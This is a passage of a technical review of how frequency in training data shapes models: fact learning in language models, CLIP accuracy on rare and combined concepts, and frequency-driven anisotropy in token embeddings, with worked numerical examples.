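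Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They found that paraphrasing helps only when the model processes relatively few texts between updates to its weights. They trained OLMo-2 7B on recent research papers, court opinions and medical cases, keeping the amount of relevant text the same. Repeating the originals gave 37.2 percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts, and adding nine paraphrases gave 37.5 percent. Replacing the originals with blog posts, textbook passages and question-and-answer pages that explained the same material gave 42.3 percent, even though these contained the exact answers less often.

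The variety of training examples also affects whether a model can apply a fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. After training on one repeated statement of the fact, the models often restated it without answering the question. This happened much less often after training on 24 varied examples. Longer training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact.

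### Can other facts supply the variety?

A rare fact may appear in only one form in the training data, even when many other facts appear in varied forms. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the varied facts help a model learn the rarer ones by adding 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to the pretraining data. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. A probe could also read facts about these people from their names more easily. Adding books and Wikipedia articles instead didn't help, so the extra text apparently has to resemble the text about the rarer people.

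In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small pretrained model, on the capitals of invented countries. They stated each capital only in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model could complete that sentence, but it never produced the capital after "- Capital of X:", even when they trained it four times as long. When it had first learned other capitals in five different forms, none of them the list form, it succeeded 97.7 percent of the time. Earlier practice with currencies worked nearly as well, at 90 percent. The model had learned a way of retrieving facts that it could apply to new ones.

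This may explain why repetition in a single form sometimes works very well. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained Qwen model memorize 100 book-author pairs, each joined by a meaningless symbol. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 of the pairs, written in ordinary language. With three passes through the original list before fine-tuning, the model answered 35 percent of differently worded questions correctly. With six passes it answered 89 percent, and with ten, 98 percent.

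In this experiment, more repetition clearly made the facts more useful. But the model had already learned many ways of asking about books and authors, and only the symbol separated the two names in each pair, so the text contained nothing else that could help predict the second name. Allen-Zhu and Li's model had neither advantage when it was trained on one biography 540 times.

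## How does concept frequency affect models of images and text?

Researchers can test linear structure more directly in models that match pictures with captions than in language models. The most widely studied of these models turn a picture into one vector and a phrase into another, then take the dot product to measure how well they match. Because this last step is already linear, researchers don't have to fit a linear map.

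### How CLIP compares pictures with words

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a vector x, and the other turns a caption into a vector t of the same length. Developers train both on pairs of pictures and captions from the web, in batches of hundreds or thousands. For each picture, the model gives caption j in the batch the probability

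p(j | x) = exp(x · t_j / T) / Σ_k exp(x · t_k / T),

where T is a scaling constant. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each picture's own caption, plus the same quantity with pictures and captions swapped. Training therefore raises the dot products of true pairs and lowers those of mismatched pairs in the same batch.

CLIP's ideal scores have much the same form as word2vec's. If a batch contains one true caption for picture x and many random ones, the probability that caption t is the true one is proportional to P(t | x)/P(t). With unlimited data and capacity, the score x · t/T would therefore equal the PMI of the picture and the caption, plus a constant. As with word embeddings, any effect of frequency would then have to come from limited data, training or capacity.

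Zero-shot classification labels a photo without further training. A researcher writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the label whose caption's vector has the largest dot product with the photo's vector. Suppose the photo's vector is (0.6, 0.8), the "dog" caption's is (0.8, 0.6) and the "wolf" caption's is (1, 0). The dot products are 0.96 for "dog" and 0.6 for "wolf", so the label is "dog".

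The choice between the two labels depends only on the sign of x · (t_dog − t_wolf), so it works exactly like a linear probe, except that the weights come from the model's text vectors rather than from training on labelled photos of dogs and wolves. Zero-shot accuracy therefore measures how well a concept can be read along the direction its name provides. A wrong answer can mean that the picture's vector lacks the information or that the text vector points in a poor direction.

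### Counting 4,029 concepts

The term "zero-shot" suggests that a model can recognize things it never encountered in training. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) checked how often the concepts in standard tests appear in the training data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. The concepts were the labels in 17 classification datasets, the objects mentioned in the captions of two retrieval datasets, and the objects mentioned in the prompts of eight image-generation datasets. They include fish, aircraft models and actions such as brushing teeth.

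They counted each concept in three ways. The caption count is the number of captions that contain the concept's words, so it has the usual weaknesses of string matching. For the image count, they used RAM++, a model that tags images with concepts from a list, and accepted a tag only if its probability was above 0.7. The matched count, which they used for their main results, is the number of pairs in which both the caption and the image contain the concept.

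The tests covered ten CLIP models trained on four datasets, ranging from CC-3M, with about 3 million image-caption pairs, to LAION-400M, with about 400 million. For every model, average classification accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the matched count. Performance on retrieval, which is finding the picture that belongs to a caption or the reverse, rose the same way. The trend also appeared when only captions or only images were counted, with different prompts, and in two variants of CLIP with modified training objectives.

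Udandarao and colleagues tested 24 image-generation models trained on LAION-Aesthetics, a set of pictures chosen for their looks. Automatic scores for beauty and for agreement with the prompt rose with concept frequency too, though less clearly. The agreement score relies on CLIP, which is less accurate for rare concepts. Existing human ratings showed inconsistent trends, so the researchers ran a small study in which six people compared Stable Diffusion's "headshots" of 360 public figures with real photos. The headshots tended to be more accurate for people whose names appeared more often in the captions.

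### What equal gains cost

A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n,

where n is the number of examples and b is the gain from having ten times as many. The table gives average accuracy at different matched counts for two models with the same type of image network.

| Matched examples | Trained on CC-12M | Trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 51.8% |
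| 1–10 | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

For CC-12M, accuracy rises by 31.5 points over the three steps from the second row to the last, so b is about 10.5. If the line held for a single concept with 50 examples, adding 450 more would raise accuracy by about 10.5 points. The same gain again would take another 4,500 examples, and a third would take another 45,000. For LAION-400M, b is about 6.2, so a gain of ten points would require multiplying the number of examples by about 41. The phrase "exponential data" in the paper's title refers to this growth in the number of examples needed.

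The table also shows that a concept's own count explains only part of a model's accuracy on it. The LAION-400M model was more accurate on concepts with no matched examples than the CC-12M model was on concepts with 100 to 1,000. Some of those zeros must be counting errors, since the strict tagging threshold misses some pictures. But the LAION-400M model was also much more accurate in every other row. LAION-400M is more than 30 times as large as CC-12M, so a concept with 500 matches in LAION-400M is generally much rarer on the web than one with 500 matches in CC-12M. The LAION-400M model must have benefited from the rest of its data, or from the longer training that usually accompanies a larger dataset. A rare word in word embeddings can also benefit from common words that vary with it.

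### Near-duplicates, mismatched captions and rare species

Common concepts are more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could produce the trend. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues examined a CLIP model trained on a 200-million-pair version of LAION with the 50 million pairs most similar to test pictures removed. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. According to the paper's main text, the removed pairs were those most similar to all the test sets, but the appendix mentions only ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 classes, so the control may be weaker for the other tests.

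The trend also appeared in a model trained only on SynthCI-30M, a collection of 30 million generated pictures and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. The trend is therefore less likely to come from a peculiarity of web photos, such as better pictures of popular subjects.

Many web captions don't describe their pictures. Udandarao and colleagues called a pair misaligned if the picture and the caption shared none of the listed concepts. They found that 5 percent of pairs in LAION-400M were misaligned, and 36 percent in YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr. When they checked 200 pairs from each dataset by eye, they judged 7 and 40.5 percent misaligned, respectively. LAION's makers had already used CLIP to discard poorly matched pairs.

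Captions also leave out much of what a picture shows. A texture is visible in almost any photo, but CLIP can learn a word for it only if the word appears in captions. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) sorted visual concepts into groups such as colours, textures and camera angles. CLIP models trained on LAION-400M were generally better at recognizing concepts from groups whose terms appeared more often in captions.

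Udandarao and colleagues built "Let It Wag!" to test rare concepts directly. It has 130,000 web pictures of 290 concepts that appear very rarely in training data, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet. The table shows models that share one type of image network.

| Training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
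| CC-12M | 37.4% | 11.5% |
| LAION-400M | 67.0% | 39.1% |
| LAION-2B | 70.2% | 44.2% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| DataComp | 73.5% | 52.9% |
| DataComp-DFN | 76.2% | 56.6% |

In its text, the paper reports that accuracy was up to 20 points lower on rare concepts, but its results include gaps of up to 37 points. The gap was smaller for the strongest models. The best one, a larger network trained on DataComp-DFN, scored 71.9 percent on Let It Wag! and 83.4 percent on ImageNet.

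### Rare, or just difficult?

The log-linear trend comes from comparing different concepts, so it doesn't show how performance on one concept would change if a developer added pictures of it. Rare concepts also tend to be difficult. Let It Wag!, for example, contains many bird species and aircraft variants that most people couldn't tell apart.

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet classes was only weakly correlated with how often the classes appeared in captions. The correlation was weaker than in ordinary classifiers trained on fixed labels, and it shrank as the training data grew.

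In their rarest classes, accuracy depended heavily on how hard the class was to recognize. By their count, 29 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes appear fewer than ten times in YFCC-15M, yet a model trained on that dataset was at least 50 percent accurate on 12 of them. Potter's wheels and curly-coated retrievers each appeared once, but the model was right 72 percent of the time on the wheels and only 6 percent of the time on the retrievers. A potter's wheel looks like few other things in ImageNet, while a curly-coated retriever has to be distinguished from more than a hundred other dog breeds.

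The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the concepts with similar counts, which removes most of the scatter and makes the trend look very regular. Wen and colleagues compared individual classes, where the scatter remains. When they also averaged within groups, rare classes did worse, although many of them did well individually. Frequency can therefore predict the average accuracy of a hundred rare concepts quite well but predict the accuracy of any one of them poorly. Frequency predicted accuracy better on some specialized tests, including those of birds, flowers and satellite images.

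Counting errors could create a false trend. If RAM++ and CLIP both fail to recognize the same obscure birds, RAM++ will undercount them, and low counts will go with low accuracy even if frequency has no effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because counts based on captions alone gave the same trend. Still, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2025) report in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* that RAM++ sometimes tags things incorrectly and that its confidence scores can be unreliable, so they added another model that has to locate each object in the picture.

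Accuracy dipped for some of the most common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues attribute this to words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "fly", and to broad words such as "dog", which covers many breeds that ImageNet treats as separate classes.

### Changing the frequencies

Wen and colleagues came closer to an experiment on single concepts. They took a dataset of about 450,000 captioned ImageNet pictures and cut the rarest classes to one example each, or to none. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this data failed on those classes. A model that used a fixed text network from an already trained CLIP did much better, even though its image network had trained on few or no pictures of those classes.

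A shortage of examples can prevent a model from learning a concept, but a good text vector can partly make up for it. If the vector for an unfamiliar dog breed is already well placed relative to the vectors for other breeds, the image network can learn from images of those breeds which visual features correspond to which directions. But the text network that supplied this help had learned from hundreds of millions of other pairs, which probably included the missing classes.

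Experiments by Wen and colleagues also suggest why CLIP is less affected by imbalance than an ordinary classifier. At each training step, an ordinary classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 classes, so common classes always compete with rare ones. CLIP compares each picture only with the captions in the same batch, which covered about 600 classes in a batch of 1,024 pairs from this dataset. When the researchers limited an ordinary classifier to a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes dropped to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions.

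Ghosh and colleagues tried to balance the concepts themselves. They tagged 128 million image-text pairs with 12,253 concepts and then trained CLIP models on batches with a nearly even spread of them. Their method draws 20,480 pairs at random and keeps 4,096, choosing one at a time. A pair's score is the average, over the concepts in its picture, of

(t_c − n_c)/t_c + 1/F_c,

where t_c is the most times concept c should appear in the batch, n_c is how often it appears so far, and F_c is its count among the 20,480 pairs. A concept that has reached its limit scores zero. With invented numbers, suppose that the limit is 10 for both dogs and ocarinas. If the batch already has eight of the 2,000 available dogs, another dog scores about 0.2. If it has none of the four available ocarinas, an ocarina scores 1.25 and goes in first.

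Compared with random batches, this raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 7 percentage points after the same number of training examples, and also improved accuracy on the Let It Wag! benchmark. That is good evidence that the mix of concepts matters, but the method changes thousands of concept frequencies at once. It also considers each pair about five times, so it can reuse a picture of an ocarina several times while the random baseline uses it about once. And it may skip pictures with no clear subject, which would improve the data for a reason other than the mix of concepts.

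The Let It Wag! results allow a rough comparison between balancing a dataset's concepts and enlarging it. MetaCLIP's data selection method limits the dominance of common concepts. With the same image network, the MetaCLIP-400M model scored 7.4 points higher than the LAION-400M model on Let It Wag!, but only 3.8 points higher on ImageNet. It also scored slightly higher on both benchmarks than the model trained on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many pairs. These datasets differ in more than balance, though. DataComp-DFN, which uses a trained network to filter out poor pairs, produced a better model than MetaCLIP-400M.

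Developers of newer models also balance the concepts in their training data. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model whose developers selected 1.7 billion Instagram pictures for balanced coverage of visual concepts. For *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), a model that answers questions about pictures, the developers chose 85 million pictures with a method that favours rare concepts. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that many visual concepts are rare in raw web data and describes a processing step to correct for this. In *WeLM-Image* (2026), an image generator, each concept has a quota of training pictures. These choices show that developers still regard rare concepts as a problem, but not how strongly accuracy depends on frequency in the finished models.

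### Common objects in uncommon pairs

No dataset can include every combination of objects, so it matters whether a model trained on two objects separately can recognize them together. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on pictures whose objects all appeared in its training data, but never all together. CLIP found the right picture for a caption about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. It did slightly worse at finding the right caption for a picture.

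Its success rose with the logarithm of the geometric mean of the objects' counts. For two objects with 100 and 1,000,000 examples, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary mean is 500,050. One rare object can therefore lower success on a combination even when the other object is common. Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often each object appears instead of collecting every combination.

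Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that combinations of concepts do matter. They calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of pairs of words in LAION-400M's captions, which measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. They used only words that appeared more than 10,000 times. They then generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object from ImageNet with something else. CLIP's accuracy at naming the ImageNet object was 14 percentage points higher for the 5 percent of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5 percent with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, which must come from averages over many pictures, since CLIP's answer to any one picture is either right or wrong.

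The image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photos. The correlation was 0.75 and the gap was 10 points, even though the main object in each photo was unchanged. After they finetuned CLIP on edited photos, the gap fell to 1 point on new edited photos, but the correlation hardly changed on the generated images. Larger CLIP models reduced the original gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives pictures through CLIP, had the same problem. On two sets of questions about pictures, its accuracy was about 15 points higher for word pairs with the highest PMI.

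CLIP's objective suggests how both studies could be right. Suppose that the vector for a picture of a broom and a dustpan is roughly the sum of a vector for each. The score for the label "broom" is then

t_broom · v_broom + t_broom · v_dustpan.

Pictures of dustpans often come with captions about brooms, so the second term is high. If the broom is next to a trumpet, that term is lower and another label may score higher, even though the model represents the broom as well as before. In Wiedemer and colleagues' retrieval test, the caption usually names several of the objects, so each named object can contribute directly to the score. Their definition of a new combination is also quite loose, since a picture with five objects counts as new if the five never all appeared together in training, even if every pair did.

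### Abstract concepts and the cues behind them

A picture can't show anger directly, and captions use abstract words such as "angry" much less than concrete ones. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose that image models recognize abstract concepts through concrete cues, such as fire or a scowling face.

They tested this on icons with a CLIP model trained on a DataComp dataset. At each layer, they replaced part of the computation with a transcoder, a network that approximates the original using only a small share of its many features at a time. They then traced which features contributed to the score for "angry" and labelled those features with the concrete things they tended to occur with. They measured each feature's importance by passing one unit of credit back from the output through the layers, dividing it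 in proportion to each feature's contribution.

If the model learned these cues from word associations, the most important cues should be the ones that captions most often mention together with the abstract word. Ding and colleagues measured this association with a version of PMI scaled between −1 and 1. Its average rank correlation with importance was only about 0.07. In the main test of 100 abstract concepts with ten icons each, the correlation was significant for 14 percent of concepts before correction for multiple tests and for none afterwards.

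The cues did affect the model's answers. When the researchers added strong noise to features that accounted for half of the credit, the probability of the correct concept fell to about a seventh of its original value. They conclude that the model's use of concrete cues isn't a simple by-product of co-occurrence in the training data.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. CLIP learns from how often pictures of fire have captions that say "angry", whether or not those captions also mention fire. Ding and colleagues counted only words that appeared together in captions, which would miss most of this evidence. Much of the credit went to colours and simple shapes, which people seldom describe in a caption about anger. The researchers also based the feature labels partly on another AI model's descriptions of the icons, and noise in those labels would push the correlation towards zero.

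A better test would use a tagging model to count how often pictures containing each cue are captioned with the abstract word. If those counts also failed to predict which cues matter, co-occurrence would be a much weaker explanation. The study also didn't compare accuracy on common and rare abstract words, so its low correlation isn't evidence against the log-linear trend.

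## Why do common and rare words occupy different parts of embedding space?

Frequency also affects the vectors a language model stores for its tokens, regardless of what the words mean. Each token has an input embedding, which the model looks up before the first layer, and an output embedding, whose dot product with the final hidden state is the token's score. Many models use the same vectors for both, which is called weight tying.

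In many models, word embeddings are anisotropic, meaning they spread unevenly over directions. As a result, even unrelated words have vectors that point in similar directions. Common and rare words also tend to lie in different regions, which makes it harder to find a direction that represents a concept.

### Two measures of uneven spread

The simpler measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words. It is near 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions and near 1 if they nearly all point the same way. The other measure, the partition-function ratio, also takes the vectors' lengths into account. For any direction c of length 1, let

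Z(c) = Σ exp(c · v_w),

summed over every word w in the vocabulary. If the vectors spread evenly, Z is about the same whichever way c points. The ratio of its smallest value to its largest is then close to 1, and a ratio near 0 means strong anisotropy. Checking every direction is impractical, so researchers usually check only the main axes of the set of vectors.

Four words with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have an average pairwise cosine of −0.33, which would approach 0 with many evenly spread vectors. Z lies between 5.04 and 5.09 in every direction, so the ratio of its smallest to its largest value is 0.99. Adding (2, 0) to each vector gives (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1). This raises the average cosine to 0.86 and lowers the ratio to 0.02, although the words keep the same positions relative to one another. Subtracting the mean vector, (2, 0), restores the original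 vectors and both original values.

A cosine similarity therefore means little without a baseline. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (Bihani and Rayz, 2021) gives the example of two words with a cosine of 0.9. If random words in the same model average 0.95, those two words are less alike than an average random pair.

### Frequency in the strongest directions

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the vectors from word2vec and similar programs share a large mean, and that much of the remaining variation lies along a few directions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the next most variation, and so on. A word's position along the top two components was related to its frequency. They subtracted the mean from every vector, then removed each vector's components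 along the top few directions. This improved results on tests such as judging how similar two words are.

A language model has a particular reason to store frequency. Word2vec's dot products approximate PMI, which cancels out how common each word is, but a language model has to predict the word itself. As Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, its dot products must approximate

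log P(word | context) = PMI(word, context) + log P(word),

apart from a constant for each context. The last term is the same in every context. A model can supply it by giving all final hidden states a shared component and placing each output embedding along that direction according to the word's log frequency. A word that makes up one token in 100 would then lie 9.2 units further along than a word that makes up one in a million, because 9.2 is the natural logarithm of 10,000.

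Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found such a direction in BERT and GPT-2. Just before scoring the tokens, these models add a learned vector b, called a bias, to the hidden state h. The score of a token with output embedding w is then

(h + b) · w = h · w + b · w.

Since b · w doesn't change with the context, it favors the same tokens in every prediction. In GPT-2 small, it had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the tokens' frequency in the training data. Removing b shifted the model's predictions from common tokens to rare ones and raised their divergence from the corpus frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83, where 0 would be a perfect match. In the largest GPT-2, the divergence rose only to 0.17, so larger models evidently handle frequency mostly by other means.

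The direction adapts to word frequencies in new training data. After Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between b · w and word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Frequency also accounts for some of the anisotropy. Removing the direction of b from BERT's output embeddings lowered their average cosine similarity from 0.15 to 0.09.

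### How training pushes rare words the same way

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed that rare words cluster because of how next-token prediction updates the output embeddings. For a context with final hidden state h in which the next token is t, the loss is

L = −w_t · h + log Σ exp(w_j · h),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's embedding is

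- (p − 1)h if the token comes next
- ph if another token comes next.

Training moves each embedding against the gradient of the loss, so it pulls a token's embedding towards h whenever that token comes next and pushes it slightly away from h whenever another token does.

The pushes matter because hidden states share a common component. Each one is m + d, where m is the average hidden state and d is particular to the context. If a model has 50,000 tokens and starts by giving each a probability of 1/50,000, then over a million tokens of text the pushes on any one embedding add up to about −20m, because the d parts largely cancel. A token that comes next 1,000 times also receives pulls that total about 1,000m, so its embedding moves a long way in the direction of m. A token that comes next only once receives a pull of m + d, so its embedding moves by about −19m + d.

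Another token that comes next once moves by −19m + d′, where d′ belongs to a different context. If m, d and d′ are mutually perpendicular and equally long, the cosine of the two movements is 361/362, or about 0.997, so the two tokens move in almost the same direction even if they have nothing in common except that they are rare.

The pushes weaken as the model learns to give rare tokens lower probabilities, and movement along m stops once pushes and pulls balance. For a token that never appears, they never balance. Gao and colleagues proved that such a token's best embedding is infinitely far away if some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state. That direction exists when the hidden states don't surround the origin, and Gao and colleagues argue that they almost never do in models with layer normalization. For a rare word that does appear, almost all of the loss comes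 from sentences without it. Those sentences are nearly the same for any two rare words, so the words' best embeddings lie close together.

In Gao and colleagues' English-to-German translation model, the embeddings of almost every pair of words had a positive cosine similarity. Word2vec's embeddings, by contrast, were spread around the origin, at least in a two-dimensional plot.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*. They trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and found that the embeddings of the rarest fifth of the vocabulary drifted away first and the others followed. When they froze the rare embeddings at their starting values, the partition-function ratio for the whole vocabulary was 0.74, versus 0.29 in ordinary training, and predictions of common tokens improved slightly.

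They then blocked only parts of the push on rare tokens. Blocking the part that comes from contexts where another rare token is next made little difference (0.32). The damage came from contexts where a common or medium-frequency token is next. Their proposed remedy, which weakens the push on a token according to how rare it has recently been, raised the ratio from 0.38 to 0.81. It also lowered the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between, from 439 to 75 on rare tokens, and hardly changed it on common ones. These experiments are good evidence that the push causes anisotropy in a small model's output embeddings.

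### The optimizer's part

But the push can't be the whole mechanism. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that the pushes and pulls at each training step cancel exactly over the whole vocabulary, because the probabilities add up to 1. In the example above, a few common tokens move a long way towards m while thousands of rare ones move a short way in the opposite direction, so the average embedding stays where it was. The cancellation holds for plain gradient descent, which multiplies every slope by the same learning rate.

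Most developers use a different algorithm, Adam, which divides the update to each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes. Rare tokens have small slopes, so Adam scales up their updates. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average squared slope is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so a token with a thousandth of the frequency gets a learning rate about 32 times as high. The pushes on rare tokens then outweigh the pulls on common ones, and the whole vocabulary drifts away from the origin.

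Their remedy, Coupled Adam, gives all embeddings the same learning rate. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it raised the partition-function ratio from 0.10 to 0.83 and cut the average embedding's length from 82 percent of a typical embedding's length to 3 percent. Some drift returned in larger models, which the researchers suspect comes from weight tying.

### Farther out and farther apart

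Li and colleagues' measurements of BERT's embeddings seem to contradict the picture of rare words huddled together.

| Frequency rank of the words | Average length | Average distance to the three nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

Rare words lie farther from the origin and farther from their neighbours. But Gao and colleagues' argument is mainly about direction, and words with long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. The distance to the nearest words, divided by the average vector length, is 0.81 for the most common group and 0.90 for the rarest, so most of the difference in distance comes from length.

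Whether rare tokens have longer embeddings than common ones can depend on the optimizer. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models, rare tokens' embeddings were longer with ordinary Adam and shorter with Coupled Adam.

### Sharing the pull with similar words

Another remedy gives rare words more pulls instead of weakening the pushes. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely et al., 2024) uses the example of "obnebulated", an obsolete verb meaning obscured by mist. Normally, training pulls its embedding towards a hidden state only when "obnebulated" is the correct word. The paper's method gives the correct word only part of the pull and shares the rest among words that play similar grammatical roles, so a rare verb's embedding also gets a small pull whenever another verb is correct.

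They tested the method on a small version of RoBERTa trained on 10 million tokens. To measure frequency bias, they had the model choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, then compared its accuracy on pairs where the grammatical sentence had the more common words with its accuracy on pairs where the grammatical sentence had the rarer ones. They measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between hidden states, multiplied by 100.

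| Training | Frequency bias (points) | Anisotropy | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.8 | 51.3 | 71.4% |
| Half of the credit shared equally among all words | 2.7 | 40.3 | 73.0% |
| Half of the credit shared among similar words | −0.2 | 33.8 | 72.1% |
| Shared among similar words, less and less over training | 5.2 | 31.0 | 72.2% |

Over the second half of training, frequency bias and anisotropy correlated at 0.73 across models and checkpoints. But the model with the lowest anisotropy had a bias of 5.2, so the two don't always change together. Sharing credit equally among all words also produced much of the benefit, so grammar is only part of the reason the method works.

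### Is frequency the main cause?

The argument about pushes and pulls applies to output embeddings, so it doesn't directly explain anisotropy in the hidden states of middle layers, which the model never compares with output embeddings. Diehl Martinez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nathan Godey and colleagues that attributes anisotropy to the way attention develops during training. If that is right, anisotropy could appear even in a model whose tokens were all equally common.

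Bihani and Rayz's results suggest that the cause differs between models. They examined hidden states from every layer of four older models. Common and rare words separated visibly along the top two principal components in BERT and XLNet, but not in GPT-2 or ELECTRA. Yet GPT-2 was extremely anisotropic. Its top ten components accounted for up to 97 percent of the variation, compared with 17 to 24 percent in BERT, and a single component accounted for most of the variation in GPT-2's middle layers.

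A few extreme values could produce a figure like 97 percent. Many models have "massive activations", values about 1,000 times the average that appear only on particular tokens or at particular positions, such as the start of a text. If one hidden state in 100 had such a value in one of 768 dimensions, and all the other numbers varied by about 1, that dimension would account for about 93 percent of the variation. But the average cosine would hardly change, because only one pair in 10,000 would consist of two such hidden states. Massive activations could therefore explain why one component dominates, but not why most random pairs are similar. Bihani and Rayz did not test for them.

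If most pairs of hidden states are similar, most hidden states must share something. Outlier dimensions, which have extreme values for most inputs, are a better candidate for what they share. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of several thousand, in the last layer of each of eight open models. They set these dimensions to zero, or kept them and set all the others to zero.

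| Model | Outlier dimensions | Normal accuracy | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |

Removing as many random dimensions as there are outlier dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. With only its outlier dimensions, OLMo 2 predicted "the" for 21,532 of 50,000 passages. Without them, it predicted a wider range of tokens than usual. In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions clearly raise the scores of common tokens, and the other dimensions outweigh them when a rarer word fits. In those models, outlier dimensions are one way the model represents frequency, so they don't compete with frequency as an explanation. Gemma, OPT and StableLM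 behaved differently, so we can't assume this holds for every model.

These dimensions track how common the predicted token is. Macocco and colleagues cite an earlier study of BERT in which extreme dimensions tracked how common the token being read was. A "frequency direction" in hidden states could therefore refer to either token's frequency, and the two can differ greatly, as when a rare name comes before "the".

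### Measurements on newer models

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input embeddings of six open models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Average cosine | Length of the average embedding |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

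By the average cosine, only the smallest model is strongly anisotropic, although Shravan concludes from the last column that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as Llama. If all the embeddings in a model have the same length, the length of their average is that length times the square root of the average cosine. For GPT-OSS-120B, this implies embeddings that are about 100 units long but only slightly aligned. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which have the lowest average cosines, use separate tables for input and output. We would expect such models to have low values if the pushes on output embeddings cause the anisotropy, because those pushes don't act on a separate input table. Shravan did not measure frequency.

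In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured how far each token's embedding strayed from its average position over the later part of training. Common tokens moved less than rare ones in Pythia and SmolLM2, with a correlation of about −0.5 between movement and log frequency. The Adam optimizer gives rare tokens higher learning rates, which could produce this pattern. The correlations were weaker in two sizes of EuroBERT, at −0.2 and 0.1. EuroBERT learns by filling in hidden words, and its developers balanced the languages in its training data.

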